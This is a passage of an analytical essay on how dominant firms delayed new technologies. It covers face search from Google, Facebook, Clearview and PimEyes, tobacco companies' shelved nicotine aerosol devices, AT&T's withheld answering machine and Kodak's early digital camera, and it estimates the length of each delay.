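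The police became Clearview's main customers. By early 2020 Clearview counted more than 600 agencies as users, all of which had kept quiet about it. Hill heard of the company in the autumn of 2019 from a researcher who had obtained a document from the Atlanta police. Several officers ran her photograph through the app, and Clearview called to tell them to stop talking to her. About six months before her article, Clearview had shown the app to a group of state attorneys general in a private box at a Rolling Stones concert. Hill told The Markup in *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023) that they thought it was creepy, but none of them opened an investigation.

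Hill concluded that what Clearview achieved "was not a technological breakthrough, it was an ethical one". She had expected to find a technical mastermind behind the company but never did.

Clearview, however, has never been open to the general public. PimEyes, which two programmers in Poland developed, lets anyone upload a face to search for, and by 2020 it was selling subscriptions. It has fewer pictures than Clearview and does not scrape social media, but it works. Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) describes a public demonstration in which PimEyes found more than a dozen pictures of Hill without mistaking anyone else for her. It also found a picture of her five-year-old daughter that Hill had forgotten was online.

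### Restraint or immature technology

The best evidence that restraint does not account for most of the nine years between Schmidt's announcement and 2020 comes from Schmidt himself. Hill's conclusion suggests that it does, since two companies had the technology and chose not to use it. But according to the Star Tribune, Schmidt told an audience in Minnesota in late 2011 that the withheld system could photograph a room and identify the people in it, with a 50% chance of getting a given person right if that person faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online. By contrast, Clearview's app found Hill in profile in the background of someone else's snapshot, and also found her when she covered her mouth and nose.

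Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did no better than Google in 2011. Using a snapshot of each person, they identified about a third of the people they tested, according to press coverage quoted in *Automated facial recognition* (2011). Such a tool is frightening for the people it identifies, but police could hardly have relied on it.

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, brought the change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how often face recognition software fails to find the right person in a large set of police photographs. The best programs failed in 5% of searches in 2010 and 4% in 2014, but only 0.2% in 2018. Police photographs are posed and well lit, so even the 2010 figure looks much better than Schmidt's. Ordinary web photographs are harder to match, but in 2014 Facebook's researchers published DeepFace, a network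 that could tell whether two such photographs showed the same person about 97% of the time, almost as often as people could. A year later Google's FaceNet reached 99.6%.

Both companies published these methods but did not release their own products to the public, as Google later did with the transformer and LaMDA. Facebook also encouraged people to post pictures under their real names and made their profile photographs public. In 2011 a newcomer could have found only the faces online, but in 2016 it could find the method too.

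The delay for a service as good as Clearview's therefore began around 2015, when the technology worked and Facebook's employees were already using their app. When it ended depends on who counts as the public.

| What became possible | When | Time since May 2011 | Time since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone could match a face to a profile on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, with a startup's app called FindFace | February 2016 | Almost 5 years | About 1 year |
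| Clearview's founders and their contacts could search scraped photographs | January 2017 | Over 5½ years | About 2 years |
| Anyone could pay to search much of the web with PimEyes | 2020 at the latest | About 9 years | About 5 years |

Google and Facebook probably delayed good face search by one to five years by holding back. Before that, the wait was mostly for better technology. Under the delay rule, the two companies share responsibility for the delay because either could have ended it by releasing a product.

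One could reasonably argue that the delay began before 2015. A service that was right a third or half of the time might still have found users in 2011, especially if it showed them several candidates, and it would have improved with use. No startup launched one on any scale, perhaps because the technology was too poor, or perhaps because the big companies had bought the specialists. Google acquired the maker of the software that the Carnegie Mellon researchers used. Facebook bought Face.com, an Israeli startup, in 2012 and shut the service that let other developers use its software. A firm that buys its potential rivals and then holds back prolongs its own restraint, whether or not it means to. If those purchases kept startups from launching, the companies also delayed a crude version of face search by up to five years.

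### Why the large companies stayed out

By December 2026, almost seven years after the exposure of Clearview, neither Google nor Meta had released a search engine for strangers' faces. Allyn's *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, which appeared soon after Hill's book, reported a view among technology watchers that the large companies would eventually have no choice but to release one. It compared face search with chatbots. Google had opened its chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT.

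Clearview did not threaten the business of Google or Facebook in the way that ChatGPT threatened Google's. It sells to police forces, whose searches for suspects would not have earned either company advertising revenue. An incumbent that stays out of face search gives up possible sales but keeps all its existing revenue, so it has little reason to release a product before a newcomer does.

The public also reacted differently to Clearview than to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's users forgave its mistakes, which made releasing a chatbot less risky for the next company. When Clearview was exposed, it faced lawsuits and investigations, and websites it had scraped sent letters demanding that it stop. Face search usually harms someone other than the user, so being popular with users doesn't remove the objection. A large company that followed Clearview would have drawn more criticism than Clearview did, and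 plaintiffs could have sought more money from it.

### What the law did

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before the technology worked well. The act requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face prints, and lets individuals sue. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million to settle a claim that its photo tagging had broken this law, and a judge gave final approval in February 2021. Later that year the company switched off face recognition on its social network, though more than a third of its 1.8 billion daily users had been using the feature, according to *Facebook Doesn't See Your Face*. The events company Madison Square Garden uses face recognition in New York to turn away lawyers whose firms are suing it. It does not do this at its Chicago theatre, because Illinois law would require the lawyers' consent.

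The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the same act, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to keep its database from private companies and individuals, according to Marketplace's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI could change privacy as we know it* (2023). The settlement may have kept the better product from the public for longer than anything Google did after 2020. In a separate class action, Clearview had too little money for a large payout, so the lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in the company for the people in its database. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the deal, partly because nobody representing people nationwide had agreed to benefits the court considered "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

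European regulators went further, at least formally. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. But Clearview has no offices in these countries and disputes that their laws apply to it, and its database grew tenfold in the three years after the company was exposed. The case over Britain's £7.5 million fine reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026. Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Fines have not stopped the company so far, but an enforceable deletion order might.

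American police and immigration officers still use face recognition, and some of the results are hard to object to. A federal agent used Clearview to trace a child abuser who appeared in the background of a stranger's photograph from a bodybuilding convention. But police have also arrested people because of false matches, including a man from Atlanta who spent a week in jail over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in a similar case that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Clearview has a prototype that would start from a face and automatically research the person's background and associates (Kimery, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, 2026).

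### Meta's glasses

Meta has come closest to ending its restraint. On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported that the phone app for Meta's camera glasses contained dormant code for a feature called NameTag. Meta had added the main parts since January, according to *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). The feature would turn each face the glasses captured into a numerical signature and compare it with profiles stored on the wearer's phone. Meta called the work "purely exploratory" and said it had made no final decision, but it removed the code the next day, when the app was already on more than 50 million phones, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026).

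Comparing faces with profiles on one phone is a smaller step than searching the web. Depending on whose profiles the phone held, NameTag might have named only people the wearer already knew. Even so, two families in Illinois and California sued over the unreleased software in September, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. In October, senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey also gave Meta until Thanksgiving to explain what safety testing it had done on the glasses.

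Even if Meta holds NameTag back, people with some skill can build the more powerful version themselves. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's glasses to PimEyes and other search services, and learned the names and addresses of strangers they met on the street. They chose not to release their program either. Meta's decision mainly affects how many people can do this effortlessly. Because its glasses are already on sale and its app is on millions of phones, Meta could increase that number faster than Clearview or PimEyes could.

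## Electronic cigarettes: tobacco companies and the newcomers

Tobacco companies were working on ways to inhale nicotine with little or no smoke about forty years before anyone sold an electronic cigarette. Lawsuits and leaks later put millions of pages of their internal papers into public archives, so their reasons for holding back are better documented than Google's. Nicotine keeps people smoking, but the tar and gases in the smoke cause most of the disease. A device that delivered nicotine alone might have kept the companies' customers alive longer, but it would also have competed with cigarettes.

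### Three devices from the tobacco companies

British American Tobacco (BAT) began Project Ariel in 1962, after its researchers had recognised that smokers depended on nicotine. Risi (2017), in *On the origins of the electronic cigarette*, treats the project as the starting point of today's devices. Ariel looked like a cigarette with a tube through the middle, which held nicotine and a substance such as water. The tobacco around the tube burned and heated this mixture into a vapour, which cooled into fine droplets that carried the nicotine to the mouth. The smoke from the tobacco escaped into the air. One of BAT's two patents gave a ratio of smoke particles to nicotine that was at most a quarter of the usual figure. BAT registered both patents in the name of Battelle, its research contractor, "for security reasons", according to a letter quoted in *The Cigarette Papers*, a book about leaked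 industry documents. BAT built a prototype but dropped the project in 1967.

R. J. Reynolds went much further with Premier. The smoker lit a piece of charcoal at the tip, and the hot air passed over beads coated with nicotine and glycerol, producing a mist that Reynolds described as 90% water and glycerol. Premier went on sale in Arizona and Missouri in October 1988. Time reported that Reynolds scrapped it after five months, having spent seven years and more than $300 million on it.

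Philip Morris came closest to the modern e-cigarette. It started work in 1990 because health worries were leading smokers to switch to products such as nicotine gum. By 1994 it had a generator that turned a liquid into a mist by passing it through a thin heated tube (Dutra, Grana and Glantz, 2017, *Philip Morris research on precursors to the modern e-cigarette since 1990*). The company then spent several years adapting the generator to deliver medicines. It returned to nicotine in 2001, and its parent company, Altria, released the MarkTen e-cigarette in 2013, 23 years after the work began.

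### Why the companies held back

Risi found that BAT abandoned Ariel to avoid endangering cigarettes, its main product. This is a clear example of the replacement effect. According to leaked papers described in Pringle (1994), in *Tobacco Advertising*, Ariel would also have made ordinary cigarettes look bad, and BAT's American subsidiary expected smokers to find it less satisfying.

A new product could make a tobacco company's ordinary cigarettes look bad as well as take sales from them. A 1986 BAT letter, reprinted in SourceWatch's *Reasons for not making a safer cigarette*, rejected a colleague's proposal for research on a "safe" cigarette, partly because the research would be expensive and would probably fail, and because people might take it as an admission that the current product was unsafe. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration…*,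 likewise attribute the industry's loss of interest in the 1980s to technical failures and to lawyers' fears of liability for its other brands. A newcomer had no past customers who could sue, so it did not have this fear.

Regulation worried the companies for a similar reason. In 1985 a small Texas company, Advanced Tobacco Products, began selling Favor, a plastic tube that looked like a cigarette and held a nicotine-soaked plug. The user inhaled nicotine vapour from it without heat or a battery. John Slade, a New Jersey doctor, objected that it weakened one of the benefits of smoking bans by helping smokers get through the hours when they could not smoke. He described his campaign in the newsletter that also carried Blum's *Counter-Advertising to Minority Groups* (1987). Seven months after his first letter, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that companies had to prove products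 containing nicotine but no tobacco were safe and effective before selling them. Advanced Tobacco Products stopped making Favor soon after the agency wrote to it.

Doctors' groups asked the FDA to class Reynolds's Premier as a drug, and the agency warned Reynolds in 1988 that the company would be selling Premier at its own risk during a review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Wants New Cigarette Put on Hold*. A Reynolds spokesman had told officials that the company would drop Premier and take the loss rather than submit it for approval (The Christian Science Monitor's *US to consider regulating \`smokeless cigarette' as a drug*). Reynolds had a good reason to refuse, because if the FDA could regulate Premier for delivering nicotine, it might claim the same power over every cigarette Reynolds sold.

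Philip Morris faced that danger in the 1990s, when the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes. Dutra and colleagues found that the company turned to medical uses because it didn't know how a nicotine device might affect tobacco regulation. Expected regulation therefore held back an incumbent more than an entrant, because Philip Morris could have given the FDA an argument against its entire business, while an entrant that lost its case would lose one product.

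The rules also pushed companies towards worse designs. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* argues that companies put tobacco into devices to avoid regulation, even when the devices would have been safer without it.

Premier failed because most people who tried it hated its taste and smell. Reynolds cited poor consumer acceptance, and the FDA had not yet ruled on the product. The US government later accused the industry of conspiring to keep safer products off the market to avoid admitting that smoking was dangerous (Convenience Store News' *Official Claims Low Sales Axed RJR Reduced-Risk Cigarette*). If the companies had such an agreement, each could hold back without fearing that a rival would release a safer product first. But Premier does not fit that accusation well, because Reynolds spent heavily on it to get ahead of its rivals.

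### Hon Lik and the first American sellers

Hon Lik, a Chinese pharmacist who smoked three packs a day, began experimenting with electronic cigarettes in late 2002. He got the idea of using propylene glycol from a method of clearing dust from the air with mist. His first prototype was a mouthpiece wired to an external circuit board, but by October 2004 his employer was selling a product called Ruyan in China, according to Newsweek's *Big Tobacco Fights Back*.

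NJOY, a small American company, began importing e-cigarettes in 2007. The FDA treated them as it had treated Favor, and in April 2009 it refused entry to one of NJOY's shipments. NJOY joined another importer's lawsuit and won. The D.C. Circuit held in *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010), named after NJOY's legal owner, that the agency could regulate nicotine made from tobacco as a drug only if the seller claimed a medical benefit. Otherwise it had to use the weaker powers over tobacco products that Congress had given it in 2009. The FDA did not extend those powers to e-cigarettes until 2016, so for more than five years American sellers faced few federal rules.

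Favor's maker had made much the same argument in 1987, that its product was a tobacco product because the nicotine came from tobacco. The FDA rejected it and nobody went to court. It is doubtful that a judge would have agreed at the time, since the 2010 decision relied heavily on a Supreme Court ruling from 2000. Still, a company with Philip Morris's lawyers could have tried, but it was a small importer that eventually went to court.

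Adam Bowen and James Monsees proposed a device as their thesis project at Stanford University in 2005. They worked mainly on loose-leaf vaporizers for years before switching to liquids around 2013, according to *Surveillance of U.S. Corporate Filings Provides a Proactive Approach*. They launched JUUL in June 2015. Plain nicotine is harsh on the throat in high doses. JUUL's liquid contained an acid that turned the nicotine into a salt, so users could comfortably inhale much more of it. By late 2018, JUUL had roughly three-quarters of the American retail market.

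### How the incumbents responded

The large companies mostly ignored e-cigarettes until 2012, then began buying e-cigarette companies and patents. Lorillard paid $135 million for the American brand Blu that April, and BAT bought a Manchester startup in December. Imperial Tobacco bought Hon's patents for $75 million in 2013 and sued 11 American companies, including NJOY, in 2014.

BAT's head of research told Newsweek that the early devices had not impressed the company and that it had expected European regulators to class them as medicines. BAT therefore backed a nicotine inhaler in 2011 that was designed to be licensed as a medicine. The rules it expected never came, and the newcomers started selling e-cigarettes without waiting for them. The inhaler got its British licence in September 2014, more than a year after BAT had put an ordinary e-cigarette on sale.

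By then BAT also had less to fear from losing cigarette sales, at least in Britain. Kingsley Wheaton, who ran its new products, pointed out that BAT had just under 10% of British cigarette sales, so a smoker who switched to its e-cigarette would probably be leaving a competitor's brand. BAT's documents also suggested that in Britain its profit margin was higher on e-cigarette refills than on cigarettes. The replacement effect is weaker for a firm with a small share of the old market than for one like Altria, which sold about half of all American cigarettes.

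In December 2018, only weeks after it stopped selling MarkTen, Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of JUUL. The price valued JUUL at about $38 billion, but regulators and parents were already blaming the company for an epidemic of teenage vaping. Altria wrote off $4.5 billion in 2019 and another $4.1 billion a few months later. By the end of 2022 it valued the stake at $250 million, and in March 2023 it gave the shares back in exchange for rights to some of JUUL's heated-tobacco technology. It then bought NJOY for about $2.75 billion. Altria's own company had built a nicotine aerosol device in 1994, but Altria spent more than $15 billion on JUUL and NJOY trying to gain a share of a market that others had created.

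### Whether the technology was ready

Defenders of the tobacco companies could say that the companies delayed e-cigarettes very little, because nobody could have made a good one much earlier. Batteries were too bulky, and early devices delivered too little nicotine. This argument has some merit. Smithsonian magazine's *Plans for the First E-cigarette Went Up in Smoke 50 Years Ago* reports that Herbert Gilbert, a Pennsylvania scrap dealer, patented a battery-heated device in 1963 but found no company willing to make it. The device contained no nicotine. Even in 2015, one British vaper dismissed cigarette-sized e-cigarettes as "little more than a placebo".

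The battery argument is strong for the 1960s but weak for the late 1990s, when Philip Morris was selling Accord, which heated a special cigarette in a battery-powered holder about the size of a pager. Smokers didn't take to it, but rechargeable batteries could evidently power a heating device that fitted in a pocket. Many of the e-cigarettes that later succeeded were also larger than a cigarette.

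A lack of knowledge about nicotine chemistry is a weaker explanation for the tobacco companies' delay. They knew a good deal about making nicotine easier to inhale, but used that knowledge for cigarettes. Reynolds patented nicotine salts as cigarette additives in 1989, 26 years before JUUL's launch, and JUUL's founders studied the industry's old documents while developing their product.

More important, e-cigarettes improved because people were buying them. *Trends in use of e-cigarette device types and heated tobacco products* notes that the first models in Britain delivered less nicotine than later ones. Small manufacturers responded with bigger batteries and refillable tanks. A crude device on sale in 1998 could have started that process six years sooner.

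### How long the delay was

The table shows figures measured from two possible starting points. Neither BAT nor Philip Morris had a finished product on the earlier date, so each figure is an upper limit.

| Starting point | What ended the wait | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ariel, 1967 | Favor goes on sale, 1985 | About 18 years |
| Ariel, 1967 | Premier goes on sale, October 1988 | About 21 years |
| Philip Morris's aerosol device, 1994 | Ruyan goes on sale in China, October 2004 | About 10 years |
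| Philip Morris's aerosol device, 1994 | NJOY starts importing, 2007 | About 13 years |

BAT kept Ariel from the public for 18 years, but probably few smokers would have wanted it. Premier worked on a similar principle, with two more decades of research behind it, and still tasted awful. By holding Ariel back, though, BAT also gave up the chance to improve it.

Philip Morris's device matters more. If the company had needed four years to make it small and cheap, twice as long as Hon took, it could have launched in 1998, six years before Ruyan. If good enough batteries were not available until 2002, the delay shrinks to two years. In the United States, the FDA would probably have blocked a launch before the Supreme Court's 2000 ruling, which leaves a delay of at most seven years until NJOY's first imports. A reasonable estimate of the delay is therefore two to seven years, and regulators share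 responsibility for it. The FDA had stopped Favor, the only newcomer willing to sell, and no other took its place for two decades.

### Smokers and teenagers

Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, and those years of delay probably added to the deaths. In an English trial of 886 people that Peter Hajek and colleagues published in 2019, 18% of those given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking a year later, compared with 10% of those given patches, gum or similar products. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, estimates that three or four more people in every hundred quit with e-cigarettes than with those products. At that rate, if a million smokers a year had tried e-cigarettes instead of gum, 30,000 to 40,000 more of them would have quit each year.

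That calculation overstates the benefit of the early devices, which delivered less nicotine than those in most of the trials. Most of the people who quit smoking in Hajek's trial were still vaping after a year, and the effects of vaping for decades are unknown. Philip Morris also might not have intended an e-cigarette to help anyone quit. Dutra and colleagues concluded that the company developed the technology to complement cigarettes, and Slade had objected to Favor on the same grounds.

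Teenage vaping is the strongest argument on the other side. The share of American high school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 12% in 2017 to 28% in 2019, largely because of JUUL. Only about 8% smoked in 2018, so many of the new users would probably never have smoked. JUUL later agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle claims by states and others that it had marketed to minors. By 2024 the share who vaped had fallen to 8%, and in July 2025 the FDA authorised JUUL's sale after deciding that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk to young people.

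In 1997, 36% of American high school students smoked. If e-cigarettes had launched around then, some of these students would presumably have vaped instead, which would have been much less dangerous, but some non-smokers would have become addicted to nicotine. The balance looks more favourable in 1998 than in 2018 because so many more teenagers were already smoking.

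## Bell's magnetic recorder and Kodak's digital camera

Tobacco companies could shelve their own devices but could not stop Hon Lik from selling his. AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephones, could block competitors' devices too. In the 1930s its laboratory built an answering machine, but managers withheld it from customers, and company rules forbade customers to connect one made by anyone else. Kodak dominated American photography but could not stop other companies from selling cameras. One of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975, and in the popular story Kodak suppressed it to protect film sales.

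### Hickman's recorder

The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen invented magnetic recording in 1898. His telegraphone stored sound on a moving steel wire and could record a message from a caller. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold* says AT&T suppressed the idea for more than half a century, which is true only if counted from Poulsen's invention. That is too early, because his machines had no electronic amplifier, which nobody had invented yet. *A Selected History of Magnetic Recording*, by Engel and Hammar, blames the machines' commercial failure on the lack of an amplifier. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995) also blames bad management, and estimates that the American manufacturer sold no more than 170 wire machines.

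Clarence Hickman, a physicist, took up the problem in 1930 as his first job at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. Earlier recorders magnetised the wire along its length. The magnetism spread, so the wire had to move past the recording head at six to ten feet a second to keep one sound from blurring into the next. Hickman used a thin steel tape and placed magnetic poles directly opposite each other on either side of it, so that the magnetism ran through the tape's thickness and hardly spread. In a 1978 letter to his great-niece, reproduced in *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999), he said the idea "did not require much brain".

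In April 1937, Hickman reported in *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* that the tape gave good sound at 16 inches a second and adequate speech at eight. A nine-inch coil held half an hour at the faster speed, and the user could erase and reuse the tape.

By then Bell Laboratories had already tested an answering machine on real callers. For six months in 1934, people who rang the laboratory heard a recorded greeting and left a message. This trial is much better evidence of a usable product than a stage demonstration, though the laboratory had engineers to repair the machine whenever it failed, and a customer such as a dentist's office would not.

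AT&T withheld one use of the recorder, on customers' telephones, but it did not keep the device secret. Hickman published an article about it in 1933 as well as the 1937 paper, and Bell eventually found a small market for its tape recorders.

### Why AT&T kept it off the telephone

The historian Mark Clark went through the company's papers for *Suppressing Innovation: Bell Laboratories and Magnetic Recording* (1993). In 1930 an AT&T executive wrote that if callers thought there was a reasonable chance of a recorder on the line, "it would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". People would hesitate to discuss a deal or an affair if the other party could keep a recording. The company that had sold the telegraphone claimed AT&T feared losing up to a third of its business, but it was a failed supplier and so not the most reliable source for that figure.

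This is close to the replacement effect, although the recorder would not have replaced telephone calls. AT&T would have earned a modest rental fee and, if its managers were right, lost some of the calls that funded the rest of its business. It also had a less risky substitute. From 1936, according to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*, small businesses could forward their calls to a switchboard where an operator wrote down the messages.

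Clark also writes that AT&T's managers distrusted any outside device because they believed good service depended on controlling the whole network and everything attached to it. That belief explains the ban on other firms' machines better than it explains the shelving of Bell's own, since AT&T would have controlled Hickman's machine completely.

The fear of lost calls seems to have been wrong. In 1947 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated long-distance service, decided to allow recorders on such calls if a regular beep warned the people talking. Americans kept making more calls every year. The beep may have helped, since a caller who heard none could assume that nobody was recording. Twenty years later, the FCC (1967) was still concerned enough to propose that telephone companies use the beep when they recorded their own customers.

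### Keeping other companies off the network

Since 1911, AT&T's terms of service, known as its tariff, had forbidden customers to use any telephone attachment that the company had not supplied. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* notes that AT&T applied the rule even to plastic covers on the directories in phone booths. A later version also covered devices that worked "by induction", picking up the telephone's magnetic field without touching its wiring. AT&T could disconnect customers who broke the rule.

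Answering machines built around phonographs were on sale in the United States from the early 1920s, but AT&T's opposition limited them to the private telephone systems of large firms. In July 1949 two newcomers, the manufacturers Jordaphone and Mohawk, complained to the FCC about this restriction. AT&T replied that a faulty machine could leave a line open and block other calls.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Doehart Corporation vs. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph Company* (1951) illustrates the opposition newcomers faced and how well their machines worked. The case concerned Mohawk's Tele-Magnet, which lifted the receiver with a mechanical arm, played a greeting from a record and recorded the message on magnetic wire. The local Bell company had threatened to cut off people who used it. Doehart, the distributor, had sold 38 in the state. Doehart's president had no technical training,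 and the machine failed to rewind properly during his demonstration. But when a commissioner and a hearing examiner each telephoned a working Tele-Magnet and left a message, it recorded both correctly.

An AT&T engineer testified that he had received four machines for testing and sent one back as unusable. On the others, the recording wire broke several times, and many messages from other telephone exchanges were hard to understand. The commission found the device impracticable and dismissed the complaint without deciding whether the ban was reasonable. The engineer worked for the company that wanted the machine kept out, but his list of faults is specific enough to believe. The commission did not mention that a maker with only a few dozen customers has little money or experience with which to fix such faults. AT&T's ban therefore helped to prolong the faults that then helped to justify it.

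The delay rule needs one more term for a case like this. Let *G* be the month in which rivals gain access to the market. A rival that is ready earlier has to wait for it, so that

arrival = the smaller of *H* and (the later of *G* and the earliest *g*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ).

In the first worked example, Rival A's release at month 22 cut short the leader's planned 36-month delay. If the leader could instead keep every rival out until month 60, the technology would arrive at month 36, when the leader itself releases it, and the full planned delay would take effect. Adding more rivals would not change this, because five firms with finished products would be kept out for just as long as one.

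### Tape recording in Germany

AT&T's control extended to American telephones but not to magnetic recording. In Dresden, Fritz Pfleumer had found a cheap way to put gold-coloured bands on cigarette paper. He used the same technique to glue powdered iron to a paper strip, which he patented in 1928 as a medium for sound. An American, Joseph O'Neill, had patented a similar strip in 1926 but never pursued it commercially, according to the Computer History Museum's *1935*. Pfleumer took his strip to the electrical company AEG, which built the recorder while the chemical company BASF replaced the paper with plastic.

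They showed the Magnetophon in Berlin in August 1935. Visitors asked for 25 or 50 machines at a time, and some wanted one combined with a telephone. It cost 1,350 Reichsmarks, more than five months' pay for a trained technician, and AEG sold only about a hundred of the improved versions over the next few years. The sound was not yet impressive. Engel and Hammar report that the 1936 model recorded frequencies up to 5,000 cycles a second, while Hickman reported 8,000 for his steel tape, with similar background noise.

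Bell was therefore not behind in 1937, but its work on steel tape languished while the Germans kept improving their recorders. In 1940 Walter Weber, an engineer at the German state broadcaster, found that adding a very high-frequency current to the signal removed most of the noise and distortion. An American wire recorder of the early 1940s used the same method, and after the war American engineers based their tape recorders on captured Magnetophons.

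There is only weak evidence that AT&T delayed tape recording as a whole, and through it the magnetic storage that computers later used. Anyone could read Hickman's paper, and AT&T could not stop a firm from selling a recorder that did not connect to the telephone. Semi Begun, who had designed steel-tape recorders in Berlin, moved to the United States in 1938 and soon began developing recorders at an Ohio company. In *Magnetic Recording Equipment*, Begun (1949) wrote that such equipment was at last available to "the man on the street", from Sears among others, and credited the pressure of the war. If Bell had marketed a dictation machine in 1937, American offices might have had one a few years sooner.

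### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

A dispute over a plastic cup weakened AT&T's control. The cup, called the Hush-A-Phone, snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had been selling it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use by the time Bell companies began telling shops and customers that the tariff forbade it. Hush-A-Phone filed a complaint with the FCC in December 1948. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) corrects popular accounts, which often say that AT&T sued the firm. The FCC took seven years to reject the complaint, and left the case idle for more than four of them after hearing the final arguments.

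The company appealed and won. AT&T had argued that the cup made the speaker's voice fainter and less clear, but conceded that customers were free to cup a hand around the mouthpiece, which had the same effect. Bazelon (1956) held for the court in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". He added in a footnote that the system seemed inherently unfair, because AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor needed the FCC's permission first.

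AT&T rewrote its tariff as narrowly as it could. The 1957 version allowed convenient gadgets but still prohibited direct electrical connections, most devices for recording two-way conversations, and anything that linked the network to another system. The last prohibition covered the Carterfone, a cradle that passed sound between a telephone handset and a two-way radio, so that a rancher or an oil worker in the field could talk to someone on the telephone. Thomas Carter, a Texan, sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966.

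AT&T defended the ban by arguing that it could not be responsible for a network full of other people's equipment, and that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, written for the FCC, Johnson (1968) found no adequate evidence for either claim. AT&T could set technical standards and exclude harmful devices, but it could not exclude harmless ones. The FCC struck down the ban in June 1968 and declared that it had been unlawful from the start.

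Even then, AT&T's next tariff let customers connect their own equipment only through a protective coupler that the telephone company supplied. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T insisted on the coupler in 1974 even for a PhoneMate answering machine that ran on four batteries. The FCC replaced couplers with a system of approved equipment in the second half of the 1970s.

### How long AT&T delayed the answering machine

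By 1951, 17 years after the trial at Bell Laboratories, AT&T was offering customers an answering machine after all. This was the Peatrophone, made by another company, which used phonograph discs instead of Hickman's tape. Recording History's *Answering Machines and the U.S. Telephone Companies after 1945* describes the first tests, in Ohio. If AT&T had needed two or three years to turn the 1934 machine into something it could lease, the delay for a business customer was about 14 or 15 years. But American factories made few civilian electronics between 1942 and 1945, so anyone without a machine by then would have waited through the war regardless. A fair range for the delay is therefore 10 to 15 years.

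Cost is the best objection to this estimate. An hour of steel tape for a competing German recorder cost about seven times as much as an hour of Magnetophon tape. But that kind of recorder ran at about 1.5 metres a second, and Hickman's recorded speech at a seventh of that speed, so it would have used a seventh of the steel. The amplifiers would still have made the machine too expensive for a household, but AT&T leased its equipment, and its customers included many doctors and small firms. Morton writes in *Answering Machines* that automatic machines were widely used in Europe while AT&T banned them in the United States.

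The ban on other firms' machines arguably caused a longer delay than AT&T's refusal to offer its own. The phonograph machines of the early 1920s were probably poor, but an ordinary customer who wanted one had to wait almost 30 years for permission to use anything similar.

Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000) puts the price of the best models at $800 to $900 around 1970. Sales quadrupled between 1982 and 1986 as the average price fell below $100, mostly because of cheap electronics. The coupler added to the cost until the late 1970s and probably discouraged manufacturers. AT&T may therefore have kept the machine out of ordinary homes for a few years longer than the technology required, but hardly for the 50 years from 1934 to the break-up of the Bell System.

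### What Sasson built

Kodak's camera was much further from being a product. In 1975 Steven Sasson, a 25-year-old engineer, was looking for a use for a new light sensor that turned an image into electrical charges. He combined it with a lens from a movie camera, a cassette recorder and 16 batteries. The camera weighed about eight pounds and took black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. The exposure lasted a twentieth of a second, but recording the picture on the cassette took 23 seconds. Viewing it required a separate playback unit and a television set.

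In *Kodak's First Digital Moment*, a 2015 New York Times article by James Estrin, Sasson recalled that executives asked him when such a camera could compete with film. He estimated that it would need about two million pixels to match the cheap film of the day, and that this would take 15 to 20 years, which proved roughly right. Two million is 200 times the prototype's 10,000 pixels, or between seven and eight doublings, which would take about 15 years at one doubling every two years.

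Kodak told the camera's inventor not to discuss it outside the company, and managers were unenthusiastic about people looking at photographs on a television. But Kodak could not have sold the camera to the public in 1975, because it had only a two-hundredth of the pixels it needed. The machine AT&T shelved, by contrast, had answered real calls for six months.

### Kodak's digital record

Kodak also kept working on the technology, which suggests it was not trying to bury the invention. In 1976 its scientist Bryce Bayer patented a pattern of coloured filters that most digital cameras still use to record colour. In 1986 the company built a sensor with 1.4 million pixels. A Harvard Business School case study, *Kodak and the Digital Revolution*, puts Kodak's spending on digital imaging research at $5 billion by 1993.

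The best evidence for the popular story comes from 1989, not 1975. By then Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, had built a camera with 1.2 million pixels and a memory card that looked and worked much like a modern professional model. Sasson told Estrin that the marketing department could have sold it but would not, because it would reduce film sales. This is a first-hand account of the replacement effect, though Sasson, as the disappointed inventor, may not be impartial.

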